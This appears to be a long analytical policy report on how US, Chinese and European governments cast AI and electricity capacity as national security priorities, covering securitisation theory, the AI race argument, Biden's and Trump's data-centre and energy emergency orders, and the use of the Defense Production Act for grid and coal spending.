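# How governments frame AI and energy capacity as national security priorities

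## Why AI and electricity are treated as matters of national security

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, which need electricity. During 2025 and 2026, governments increasingly described both AI and electricity as matters of national security, and gave that as a reason to build data centres, power plants and transmission lines faster. American officials mostly point to a race with China. In China, Britain and the European Union, the concern is more often dependence on foreign technology, though rivalry is also part of those debates.

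The fullest American statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released on 23 July 2025. The White House introduces it by saying "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, published the same day, Ford (2025) identified the plan's premise that American security rests on AI dominance. This report calls this reasoning the race argument. It is the claim that a country must build advanced AI fast because a rival, usually China, will otherwise build it first.

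### What the word "security" does

Scholars of international relations call the step from ordinary policy to security policy securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the idea its standard form in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. (The label "Copenhagen School" comes from the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, with which Buzan and Wæver were associated.)

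The theory has five parts, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out with quotations from the book. A speaker with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, called the "referent object", is usually the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures that normal procedure would not allow. Until then, the claim is only an attempt, called a "securitising move".

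When a government calls an issue a security matter, it is asking to give that issue money and attention ahead of other important issues, and to handle it outside the ordinary rules. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking points out. Governments call road safety important, but they fund it, argue about speed limits and pass seat-belt laws by the ordinary rules. After September 2001 they called terrorism a threat to survival, and on that ground they suspended civil rights, set up large surveillance programmes and went to war.

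Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* compares the word "security" to a promise or a bet, because saying it is itself an action. An official who says it claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary". Wæver even wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". A government can securitise a danger, or declare it a security problem, whether the danger is real or trivial, and the theory describes both cases in the same way. Deciding whether China's progress in AI endangers the United States therefore requires other evidence.

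In the American case, most elements of securitization theory are easy to identify. The White House presents China as a threat to the country's economic and military lead, and its measures include quicker permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The audience is harder to define, because Congress, state governments, utilities and voters each have to accept something different. Stritzel (2007) argued that the theory has internal tensions and is often too vague, and the audience for AI policy is an example of this problem. In Congress, at least, some members of both parties accept the White House's claim. The Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to "outrace" China in innovation and avoid European-style regulation, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

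A strict reader of the 1998 book might not count quicker permits as securitisation, since they are far milder than martial law. Writers on AI use the word more loosely. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, apply it when governments take AI out of ordinary policy and give it priority, whether or not they also treat it as urgent. The looser sense suits this subject better because governments have used both emergency powers and simple prioritisation.

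### From AI to power plants

Governments argue that advanced AI gives a country military and economic power. Advanced AI requires compute, the processing power that in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres, and compute requires electricity. Governments also argue that a rival is gaining ground, so the state must speed up both AI development and electricity supply.

Historical evidence supports the link between technology and national power. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the effects of early industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head, while Russia, which industrialised late, increased its own by only 7 per cent. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of its land. If AI resembles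 steam power, a lead in adopting it would be very valuable. The advantage would build up over decades, and the evidence for it would be rising productivity across the economy.

"Dominance" suggests a faster process, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes as a "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, so each improvement speeds up the next and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and defences, until it can disarm its opponents cheaply. This is the strongest version of the premise, and it requires much more evidence than weaker ones. Its supporters would have to show that AI can do the research, that the gains compound faster than rivals can copy them, and that the resulting weapons and defences would work against a state with nuclear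 weapons.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt all of this. Their best evidence is how quickly a rival can copy an advance. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson also note that many Chinese nuclear systems are hard to reach by cyberattack. Their argument that research by AI would run into diminishing returns, as other technologies have, is weaker, because people did the research in those technologies.

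The strategic value of compute depends on how much AI capability a country loses when it has fewer chips, and a large chip budget is weak evidence of that. Arbel and Tokson think that much of the American lead before o1 rested on chips, data and capital, and that o1 then moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate and not only follow. If they are right, the same stock of chips gives a smaller lead than it once did. Arbel and Tokson are among the sharper critics of the race argument, but they accept a good part of its middle step and agree that a lasting lead probably does depend on chip design, data centres and power generation.

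AI chips need electricity, but it is an open question whether electricity is the input that limits AI. Finished data centres waiting for a grid connection would be good evidence that it is, as would forecasts of electricity demand that remain high even when they exclude speculative projects. Treating electricity as a matter of national security also requires a reason why the power must be domestic, since companies can build data centres abroad.

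The White House contrasts American energy capacity, which it says "has stagnated since the 1970s", with China's rapid build-out. That date is off, because American power output roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s before going flat. President Trump promised in July 2025 that the country would add as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. China's fast-growing grid shows that it can build, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a grid also serves factories, homes and cars. To tell whether China is gaining in AI, one would need to know how much of the new power reaches data centres, how good the chips in them are, and what Chinese leaders intend, since it is disputed whether China is racing at all.

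The conclusion is a recommendation and does not follow from the facts alone. It needs evidence that government rules, rather than a shortage of turbines, transformers or electricians, cause the delay, and that lifting the rules would do less harm than waiting. The security label makes it easy to leave that evidence out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, argues that conflating AI leadership with national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Companies can make a securitising move as well as ministers can, though they need a government to supply the exceptional measure. When the US government asked for advice on its plan, Amazon replied that open markets and technological dynamism best serve national security.

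### What half a million chips draw

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and chips multiply and add billions of them to produce each word of an answer. Training involves similar arithmetic on an enormous body of text, with thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so data centers need more electricity for cooling. After training, chips continue to use electricity to answer users' requests.

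Take a site with 500,000 chips, and suppose that each draws 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling included. Both inputs are illustrative.

- Power: 500,000 × 1.4 kW = 700,000 kW, or 0.7 gigawatts (GW).
- Energy over a year of constant use: 0.7 GW × 8,760 hours = 6,132 gigawatt-hours, or about 6.1 terawatt-hours (TWh).

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, so this site would use about seven-tenths of a reactor's output. The United States uses something like 12,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person per year, including what offices and factories use. At that rate, the site's 6.1 TWh a year would supply a city of about 510,000 people, or roughly one resident per chip.

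No data centre runs at full capacity all year. At 80 per cent of full use, a 0.7 GW site consumes 4.9 TWh a year, but the grid operator must still be able to deliver the full 0.7 GW on a hot afternoon when other demand is also high. Arguments about data centres are therefore usually about peak demand in gigawatts rather than annual consumption in terawatt-hours.

### Why few scholars call it an arms race

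Politicians and journalists often speak of an "AI arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to apply the term to AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile.

Scharre tests the term "arms race" against a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. In an arms race, two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, raise their military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry rather than domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in arms races above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany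 before 1914 is a classic case. The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and entanglement, but they don't meet the one about spending. One estimate for the 2020 fiscal year found $5 billion of AI research and development in an American defence budget of over $700 billion, about 0.7 per cent. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the winners are the armed forces that learn to use the technology.

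Military AI could grow very fast without much effect on Wallace's measure, because on the 2020 figures the Pentagon could have doubled its AI spending in a single year and added only 0.7 per cent to its total budget. That is one reason to look at particular kinds of weapon, where the term "arms race" fits better. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025), a set of essays in the journal *Geopolitics*, replaces the single race with several overlapping "AI-assisted competitions" in nuclear deterrence, cyberwarfare and air warfare. Spending on autonomous systems is rising in several states, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), and Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both field drones that can find and destroy a target without explicit human permission. Scharre himself allows an "arms race in speed" in the biologist's sense. Each side automates more of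 its fighting to keep up with the other, and both may end up with less control over a war and no advantage.

Scharre prefers to describe the wider rivalry with an older term, the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, and they respond. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("the dangerous image of the AI arms race"), propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. They read 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU and found economic and status motives mixed in with security ones, and cooperation alongside competition. In an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how pressures at home can lock states into a competition as firmly as real need abroad. Wallace's definition rules out such domestic pressures as a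 cause.

How governments describe AI affects their case for building power plants to supply it. Private companies make most of the investment in AI, and most of that investment does not go into weapons. A data centre used for office work is not a weapon, regardless of how much electricity it uses, so a government that wants to build one under defence powers has to explain how it serves national defence.

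### Four questions for each case

Governments may mean to protect a technological lead, a reliable grid, social order or independence from foreign suppliers, and using the same word for these aims can hide the difference. Guo and Zhang measured which words appear near "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. Their score compares how often two terms occur within 15 words of each other with how often they would by chance. Zero means no more often than chance, and one means that they always appear together. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American texts (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.24), where the single word *anquan* means both safety and security. The American texts include President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, so the American result is partly out of date.

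Governments usually identify the threat as a foreign state, but it can also be a supplier that might cut off chips, a criminal with a capable model, or a power shortage that nobody intended. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* argues that a threat officials call global seldom affects everyone equally, so it is worth asking whose security they mean.

Which legal power a government uses, if any, separates talk from securitisation in the strict sense. A speech about an AI race has no legal force, but an emergency declaration or an export ban does, and someone can challenge it in court.

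A government can respond in four ways to catastrophic risk from AI, the chance of very large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. It can leave the risk out, as an order about permits easily might. It can recast the risk as a security threat, focusing on an enemy with a powerful tool and overlooking the possibility that nobody controls the tool. It can make the risk secondary to winning, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Or the government can address the risk directly, for instance by making developers show that they can control a system before they release it.

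Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine, which holds that AI can confer a decisive advantage, largely shares its assumptions about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become with its most pessimistic rival, the "extinction doctrine". The two differ over whether the people who build such a system can keep control of it. An official who expects AI to decide the balance of power has therefore accepted much of the case for worrying about control, and needs some reason to think that control will hold. The White House plan, which presents AI as a race to win, calls for research on the interpretability and control of AI systems, and for tests of frontier models (the most capable of their time) for national security risks.

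## President Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centres

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. According to the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), there were two security reasons for building data centres in the United States. Building AI domestically would help keep powerful future systems away from adversaries, and it would let the country avoid depending on foreign infrastructure to develop and run its own AI tools.

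Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy at the White House, gave reporters the same two reasons. He expected leading developers to want data centres of up to 5 GW for training models by around 2028, as Parvini (2025) reported in *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*. That is about seven times the power half a million chips draw. Running constantly at 5 GW, such a site would consume about 44 TWh a year, as much electricity as 3.6 million Americans use.

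The argument that building data centres at home avoids dependence on other countries is fairly strong, because no foreign government can seize or switch off a data centre on American soil. The argument that it keeps AI from adversaries is weaker, because a spy can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up, over a network from anywhere. A domestic site helps prevent this only if it is also well defended, which may be why the order set security standards for developers.

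### What developers had to promise

Biden set five principles for building AI infrastructure, meaning data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them:

- It should advance national security and American leadership in AI, which includes managing the risks of powerful future models.
- It should make the economy more competitive and leave room for small companies.
- New clean power should match the new demand.
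- Consumers' electricity costs should not rise, and AI companies should pay for what they need.
- Construction workers and nearby communities should benefit.

The Defense and Energy Departments each had to look for at least three suitable sites on their own land by 28 February 2025. Companies would then compete to lease the land, and would build and own the data centres. In the fact sheet issued with *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), the White House called these data centres "gigawatt-scale", but the order set no minimum size. It required a site where a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its time could be developed.

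The order set a fast timetable. The departments were to choose the winners by 30 June 2025 and aim to have all construction permits ready by the end of that year. Building was to start by 1 January 2026, and the sites were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Biden's order required new clean power supply that matched a data centre's electricity use hour by hour and could physically reach the site. A company could not meet this condition by buying as much solar power over a year as its data centre used while running the site on gas every night. A developer relying on solar panels would have needed storage or another source, such as nuclear or geothermal power. Gas plants qualified only if they captured at least 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

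Several other lease terms concerned security. Developers had to protect their buildings, equipment and model weights to standards the government would choose. They had to report who was investing in the site, and exclude any investor whom the Defense or Energy Secretary rejected on security grounds. They had to offer the government access to their models for national security work, and buy some American-made chips or plan how to start using them.

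Each operator had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to help evaluate models developed or run on the site for "national-security or other significant risks". This addressed catastrophic risk directly, but the order gave the institute no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model that did badly in the evaluations. A company that disliked the terms could also avoid them by building on private land.

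Biden declared no emergency, unlike President Trump, who declared one over energy six days later. The order relied on powers that the departments already had, and each secretary first had to confirm that they had the legal authority to lease a site. The order kept environmental reviews, with dedicated staff and a general study of data centres' effects done in advance. It came closest to defence powers on transmission lines, where it cited the importance of frontier AI to "the defense industrial base, critical infrastructure, and military preparedness" but only asked the Energy Secretary to consider special corridors under an existing law. This hardly counts as securitisation in the strict sense, since Biden gave AI priority within the ordinary rules.

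The order's wording did, however, give security special weight. The two secretaries had to impose the lease terms only as far as these were consistent with national defence, national security or the public interest. This gave them some room to relax any condition, including the one on clean power, if they judged that it conflicted with these interests.

### The memorandum and the chip rule

The order built on the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden issued on 24 October 2024. The memorandum's three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe and secure AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build international rules. *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) described keeping the lead in the most advanced models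 as vital to national security in the coming years.

The memorandum contained early versions of both halves of the January order. It directed the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for AI infrastructure, including clean power plants and transmission lines. It also directed the AI Safety Institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, to check whether they could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious actions on their own. This testing was voluntary for companies. The January order made cooperation mandatory, but only for companies that leased federal land.

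The Commerce Department published the companion rule on chip exports on 13 January 2025, the day before Biden signed the order. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule created a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions for some exports. More than 100 countries faced new restrictions, according to Parvini. The department also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It justified these measures on grounds of national security and foreign policy.

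Together, the two measures favoured American sites. The chip rule made it harder to build a very large chip cluster in many other countries, and the order offered land and faster permits for building one in the United States. But the order also required the State Department to plan with allies for "trusted" data centres around the world.

### Did everything come back to China?

The order does not name China. It refers to "adversaries" and to "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead". Officials were blunter in background conversations, where they spoke without being named, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The column, published on 18 January, reported that every such conversation with Biden's "high command" "came back to China", and that the officials had calculated every move and risk to keep China from winning.

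Critics of the race argument have since repeated this passage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes it and ends with "Nothing else matters, they said," omitting "basically" from the original "they basically said." That word shows that Axios was summarising what several unnamed people had told it. Just before that sentence, Axios reported that the same officials had also raised ethics, misinformation and job losses.

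Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, is the only Biden official the column names as a source, and his view was more mixed. According to the column, he thought the next few years would determine both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. He also wanted Trump to try to agree a global framework for AI with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

The administration had already held some talks of this kind. On 14 May 2024 Chhabra helped lead an American delegation that met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI risk and safety, according to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). In November 2024 the two countries reached an agreement on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats as a basis for further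 talks. These are counterexamples to "nothing else matters", but not very strong ones, because talking to a rival requires little sacrifice and doesn't slow anyone down.

The earlier chip controls are better evidence for the Axios account. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes officials who wanted to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's H100, then the company's most powerful chip. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile tests and warships. A former official recalled that this response created an "enabling environment" for the controls. In securitisation theory's terms, the response made the audience more willing to accept the claim of a threat.

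The clean power condition is probably the best evidence against the account. Officials who cared only about beating China had no reason to add it, since it made the federal sites more expensive and perhaps slower to build, although companies could still build elsewhere. Some critics also think Biden cared too little about the race. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* argues that safety "always came first" and that policies to secure the American lead came late.

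These opposite complaints are easier to understand if some officials saw China and AI risk as parts of one problem. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, key members of the administration grew more worried about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Many in Washington came to expect it soon and accept the dominance doctrine's claim of a lasting lead. These beliefs are a reason both to deny China the chips and to test American models for danger. The Axios account therefore seems right about the chip controls but overstated as a description of the whole policy.

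### Objections from industry and from liberal groups

Technology industry groups welcomed the data centre order, according to Parvini. Industry's complaints were mostly about the chip rule, which also worried some Republicans and officials in the European Union and China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected more broadly, calling talks with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying" and fearing that it would control AI by keeping it in the hands of a few large companies. The January order, at least on paper, made room for smaller organisations. It told the departments to choose at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized organisations, if they received one, and required operators to plan how to offer spare computing power to start-ups.

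Some liberal groups found the order's environmental protections too weak. But Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who had warned Biden a month earlier against fast-tracking data centres, praised the order for recognising the risks to the grid and the climate. He also said ratepayers should not bear the cost of technology companies' demand for energy.

Utility Dive reported another objection, that the order gave big technology companies more subsidies. The lease terms offer little support for this objection, since developers had to pay fair market value for the land and the full cost of power and transmission. But the order also told agencies to explore supporting the projects with loans or loan guarantees, and it allowed the Energy Department to buy transformers to encourage manufacturers to make more of them.

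*Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), reproduced in full by the policy database AGORA, directed the Energy Department to publish draft reporting requirements within 60 days, including for water use. Alan Roberson, who heads an association of state drinking water officials, said the order should have told agencies to collect information on how much water data centres use. His criticism was only partly fair given the planned requirements, but a draft for public comment would not have created a duty to report, so state officials would not have had the figures soon.

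### What became of the order and the chip rule

Whitehouse doubted that the Trump administration would carry out the order, and Trump later revoked it. He revoked Biden's main AI order, from 2023, on 20 January 2025, but the data centre order lasted until 23 July 2025, according to notes to the US Code on CounselStack. Trump released the AI Action Plan the same day. Executive Order 14318, which replaced Biden's data centre order, was also meant to speed up data centre development. Biden had required developers to cover their own costs, but Trump told the Commerce Department to offer financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, to projects that include data centres needing more than 100 megawatts (a tenth of a gigawatt) of new load, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Biden's requirements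 for hourly clean power and for cooperation with model testing ended with the old order.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the chip rule. Shortly before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

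In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said he had expected Trump to keep and refine the chip controls, because the first Trump administration had started the technology restrictions. He was surprised when the second "moved in the other direction". By September 2025 the administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China, and Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) called the race with China an "all-purpose card" that could support almost any position on AI.

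Trump's officials had an argument for the change. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that winning the race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling American chips abroad helps to win. Sullivan had heard much the same argument from Andreessen before leaving office, and told Axios that it was "a very fair point".

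## The US energy emergency and the use of defence production law

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. He found that the country's inadequate energy supply was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to its economy, national security and foreign policy.

In the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump said that high energy prices were hurting Americans, particularly those on low and fixed incomes, and that the grid was becoming less reliable. He also said that hostile foreign actors had targeted energy infrastructure and exploited the country's reliance on foreign supplies. He blamed the Biden administration, along with state and local policies in the Northeast and on the West Coast. He expected the situation to get much worse soon because of the demand for energy "to power the next generation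 of technology". That phrase is the closest the order comes to AI, and it does not name AI, data centres or China.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration like this lets the president use only powers that Congress has already written into other laws, and it lapses after a year unless he renews it. Trump told agencies to identify all their emergency powers and use them for energy projects. He also told them to use the emergency procedures of the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in rivers and wetlands, as fully as the law allowed. He required a committee that can exempt projects from endangered species law to meet at least every three months. He asked agencies to recommend using the Defense Production Act (DPA) where they needed it. This 1950 law lets the president direct or finance production considered essential to national defence.

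Unlike Biden, Trump declared a threat and changed procedures on the strength of it, which is securitisation in the strict sense.

The phrase "unusual and extraordinary threat" is a legal test in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners if such a threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. Trump did not invoke that act in January 2025, and he would have had some difficulty doing so because he blamed the shortage mainly on American politicians. He declared the emergency under the National Emergencies Act, which does not define an emergency, so he had no threshold to meet.

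President Trump renewed the national energy emergency for a year on 12 January 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026) repeats most of the original reasons and warns that too little domestic energy risks "stalling technological innovation", but like the original declaration, it does not mention AI.

### The Dominance Council and the reactor order

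On 14 February 2025 Trump created the National Energy Dominance Council, led by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, to coordinate energy policy across federal agencies and speed up permits. Trump's order lists leading the world in AI as one of several reasons to produce more energy. Burgum was much more direct about AI at the signing, where he said that the country was in an AI arms race with China and that "the only way we win is with more electricity", according to AFP's *Trump creates energy council to power AI race with China* (2025).

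Trump told the same reporters that AI plants "need at least double the electricity we have right now". The remark is better read as emphasis than as an estimate, because the figure is hard to believe if he meant the whole country's supply. The US uses about 4,100 TWh a year. Doubling that for AI would take more than 90 of the 5 GW data centres that Biden's officials foresaw, each using 44 TWh a year.

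Trump tied AI to defence most closely in Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, signed on 23 May 2025. He told the Army to start running a reactor at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. He told the Energy Department to aim to have an advanced reactor at one of its sites within 30 months, and to set aside at least 20 tonnes of enriched uranium for private reactors built on its land to power AI and other infrastructure.

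The order also directed the Energy Secretary to begin designating AI data centres at the department's sites, or working with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. The Federal Power Act defines these as facilities that are critical to the country's defence and vulnerable to losing their outside electricity supply. The designation provides a legal basis for treating only some data centres as serving national defence. The argument that they do so is fairly convincing at a laboratory that helps maintain nuclear weapons, but much less so for a commercial company that rents land next door.

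### How section 303 works

*Trump's DPA Play*, a Federation of American Scientists assessment written the week after Trump used the Defense Production Act (DPA), describes two relevant parts of the law. Title I lets the government make companies fill certain orders before others. It could, for example, require a manufacturer to serve domestic customers before exporting. Title III lets the government spend money to expand production. In March 2026 Trump gave the Energy Department direct authority over energy contracts under Title I. On 20 April he issued five "presidential determinations" under section 303 of Title III.

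The five determinations cover coal supply and baseload power (from plants that run around the clock), large-scale energy infrastructure, grid equipment, petroleum, and natural gas, according to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026). All five cite the energy emergency.

Section 303 normally requires the president to make three findings before the government can pay for anything. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), on grid equipment, is a good example of how Trump made them:

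1. **The item is essential to national defence.** Trump found this for transformers, transmission lines, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, electrical steel and the tools and raw materials for making them.
2. **American industry is unlikely to supply it in time without the president's help.** His reasons were limited domestic capacity, long waits for equipment, dependence on foreign suppliers and too little investment.
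3. **Purchases or other financial support are the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.** Trump repeated the legal wording here and gave no reasons.

The document contains no figures, including on how long utilities wait for transformers or how many the country lacks, but the claim of a shortage is one of the better-supported parts of the emergency. The Federation of American Scientists called federal attention to grid supply chains "absolutely crucial" because the country is short of transformers and breakers and relies too heavily on imports. Biden had issued a similar determination for transformers in June 2022.

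After making these findings, Trump invoked paragraph 7 of section 303(a), which allows a president to waive the first six paragraphs, including the one that requires the three findings. He cited the declared emergency and said action was necessary to avert a shortage that would "severely impair national defense capability". Trump's findings cover a whole industry, and the waiver lets Energy Secretary Chris Wright finance individual projects in it without new findings. Wright can also skip the market analysis, notice to Congress and waiting period that section 303 would otherwise require, though Akin Gump points out that other laws may still require notice or approval.

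Wright can then offer loans, loan guarantees, direct purchases, purchase commitments and cost-sharing. A purchase commitment could help a company that wants to build a transformer factory but fears that orders will stop before it has paid off the building. The government promises to buy a certain number of transformers, and the company can use that promise to borrow. If orders do stop, the government must still buy the transformers at taxpayers' expense, even if there are no other buyers.

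The determination on large-scale infrastructure is harder to defend. In *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (White House, 2026), Trump found that site preparation, engineering, permitting and early financing for large energy projects were all essential to national defence. The Federation of American Scientists thought this looked like a catch-all for anything else the administration wanted to support. Trump cited "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers", which affect almost any large project, military or not. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties. His criticism fits this determination better than the one on grid equipment, where Trump at least identified particular goods and a reason they are scarce.

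### Where the money went

The determinations provided no new money. Republicans in Congress had already put $1 billion for DPA purchases into the July 2025 budget law, available until 30 September 2027. The law gave no further direction on how to spend it, but the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

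The Federation asked in April which of the five determinations would take priority. By late October, most of the funding the Energy Department had announced was for coal, with up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California. The department had also announced up to $200 million for two transmission projects and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Coal accounts for 67 per cent of the $742 million total, transmission for 27 per cent and gas for 6 per cent. Most of these sums are upper limits, so the final shares may differ.

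Coal shipped abroad through an export terminal cannot power American data centres. Wright defended the coal spending on other grounds, saying it strengthened energy security and "strategic supply chains".

The larger transmission project has the clearest military purpose. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project to Receive Defense Production Act* (2026) describes about 223 miles of new line, which would give Alaska a second route for moving power between its main population centres and major military bases. DPA funding would cover up to $150 million of the $418 million cost. Wright said briefings from the military's Alaska Command had helped confirm the need, though he also mentioned mining.

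Electricity demand plays a larger part in the case for the other project, in Virginia and West Virginia. Its name includes the words "Large Load Growth", and in the power industry a large load is typically a data centre or a factory. The project would replace existing wires with ones that carry more current, and would monitor lines in real time so that operators can send more power through them when conditions allow. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project to Receive Defense* (2026) estimates that this would add 290 megawatts of capacity, one to four years faster than conventional upgrades. That capacity is about two-fifths of what half a million AI chips draw. The department justified the spending by citing the needs of households, businesses, military operations and defence industries, and did not mention AI or data centres.

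Some of this spending may replace older programmes. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the Department of Energy turned to DPA money as a Biden-era grant was running out. The department has also offered money that it did not describe as DPA funding to address the manufacturing shortage at the centre of the grid determination. In *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid* (2026), it offers $237 million for refurbishing grid equipment and using more American materials and parts.

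Politics may also have influenced the choice of projects. Roll Call noted that Republican members of Congress with contested seats joined Wright for the pipeline and Virginia announcements, a few weeks before the November elections. Vice President JD Vance announced DPA support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning for a Senate candidate. The waiver makes political influence harder to rule out because Wright does not have to publish a finding for each project, though the timing does not prove that any of them was a bad choice.

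Akin Gump warned in May that the DPA's core powers would lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that in September Trump let the Interior Department use some of the act's energy powers independently, as the Energy Department already could. The department's announcements of DPA projects continued through October.

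### A second emergency, over foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 Trump declared a separate emergency over the equipment that runs the grid. Executive Order 14420, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, covers power stations and high-voltage transmission but not local distribution. Trump warned that foreign-made equipment might contain hidden "backdoors" that could give another country remote access, and that a trade disruption could cut off supplies.

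Trump wrote in this order that the growth of advanced manufacturing, data centres, AI and defence production had made the country more dependent on electricity and "magnified the consequences" of an attack. He treated AI as one reason a grid failure would do more damage, but he wanted to protect the grid itself, on which hospitals and water pumps also depend.

This time Trump invoked the 1977 act on foreign threats, which suits a danger from foreign suppliers much better than it would have suited the original emergency. The order bans buying, importing or installing equipment if the Energy Secretary determines that it comes from a "Covered Foreign Entity" and poses an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, or some other unacceptable security risk. Covered entities include countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, although the order does not name it. The equipment ranges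 from transformers and turbines to batteries and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Wright had 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish the rules.

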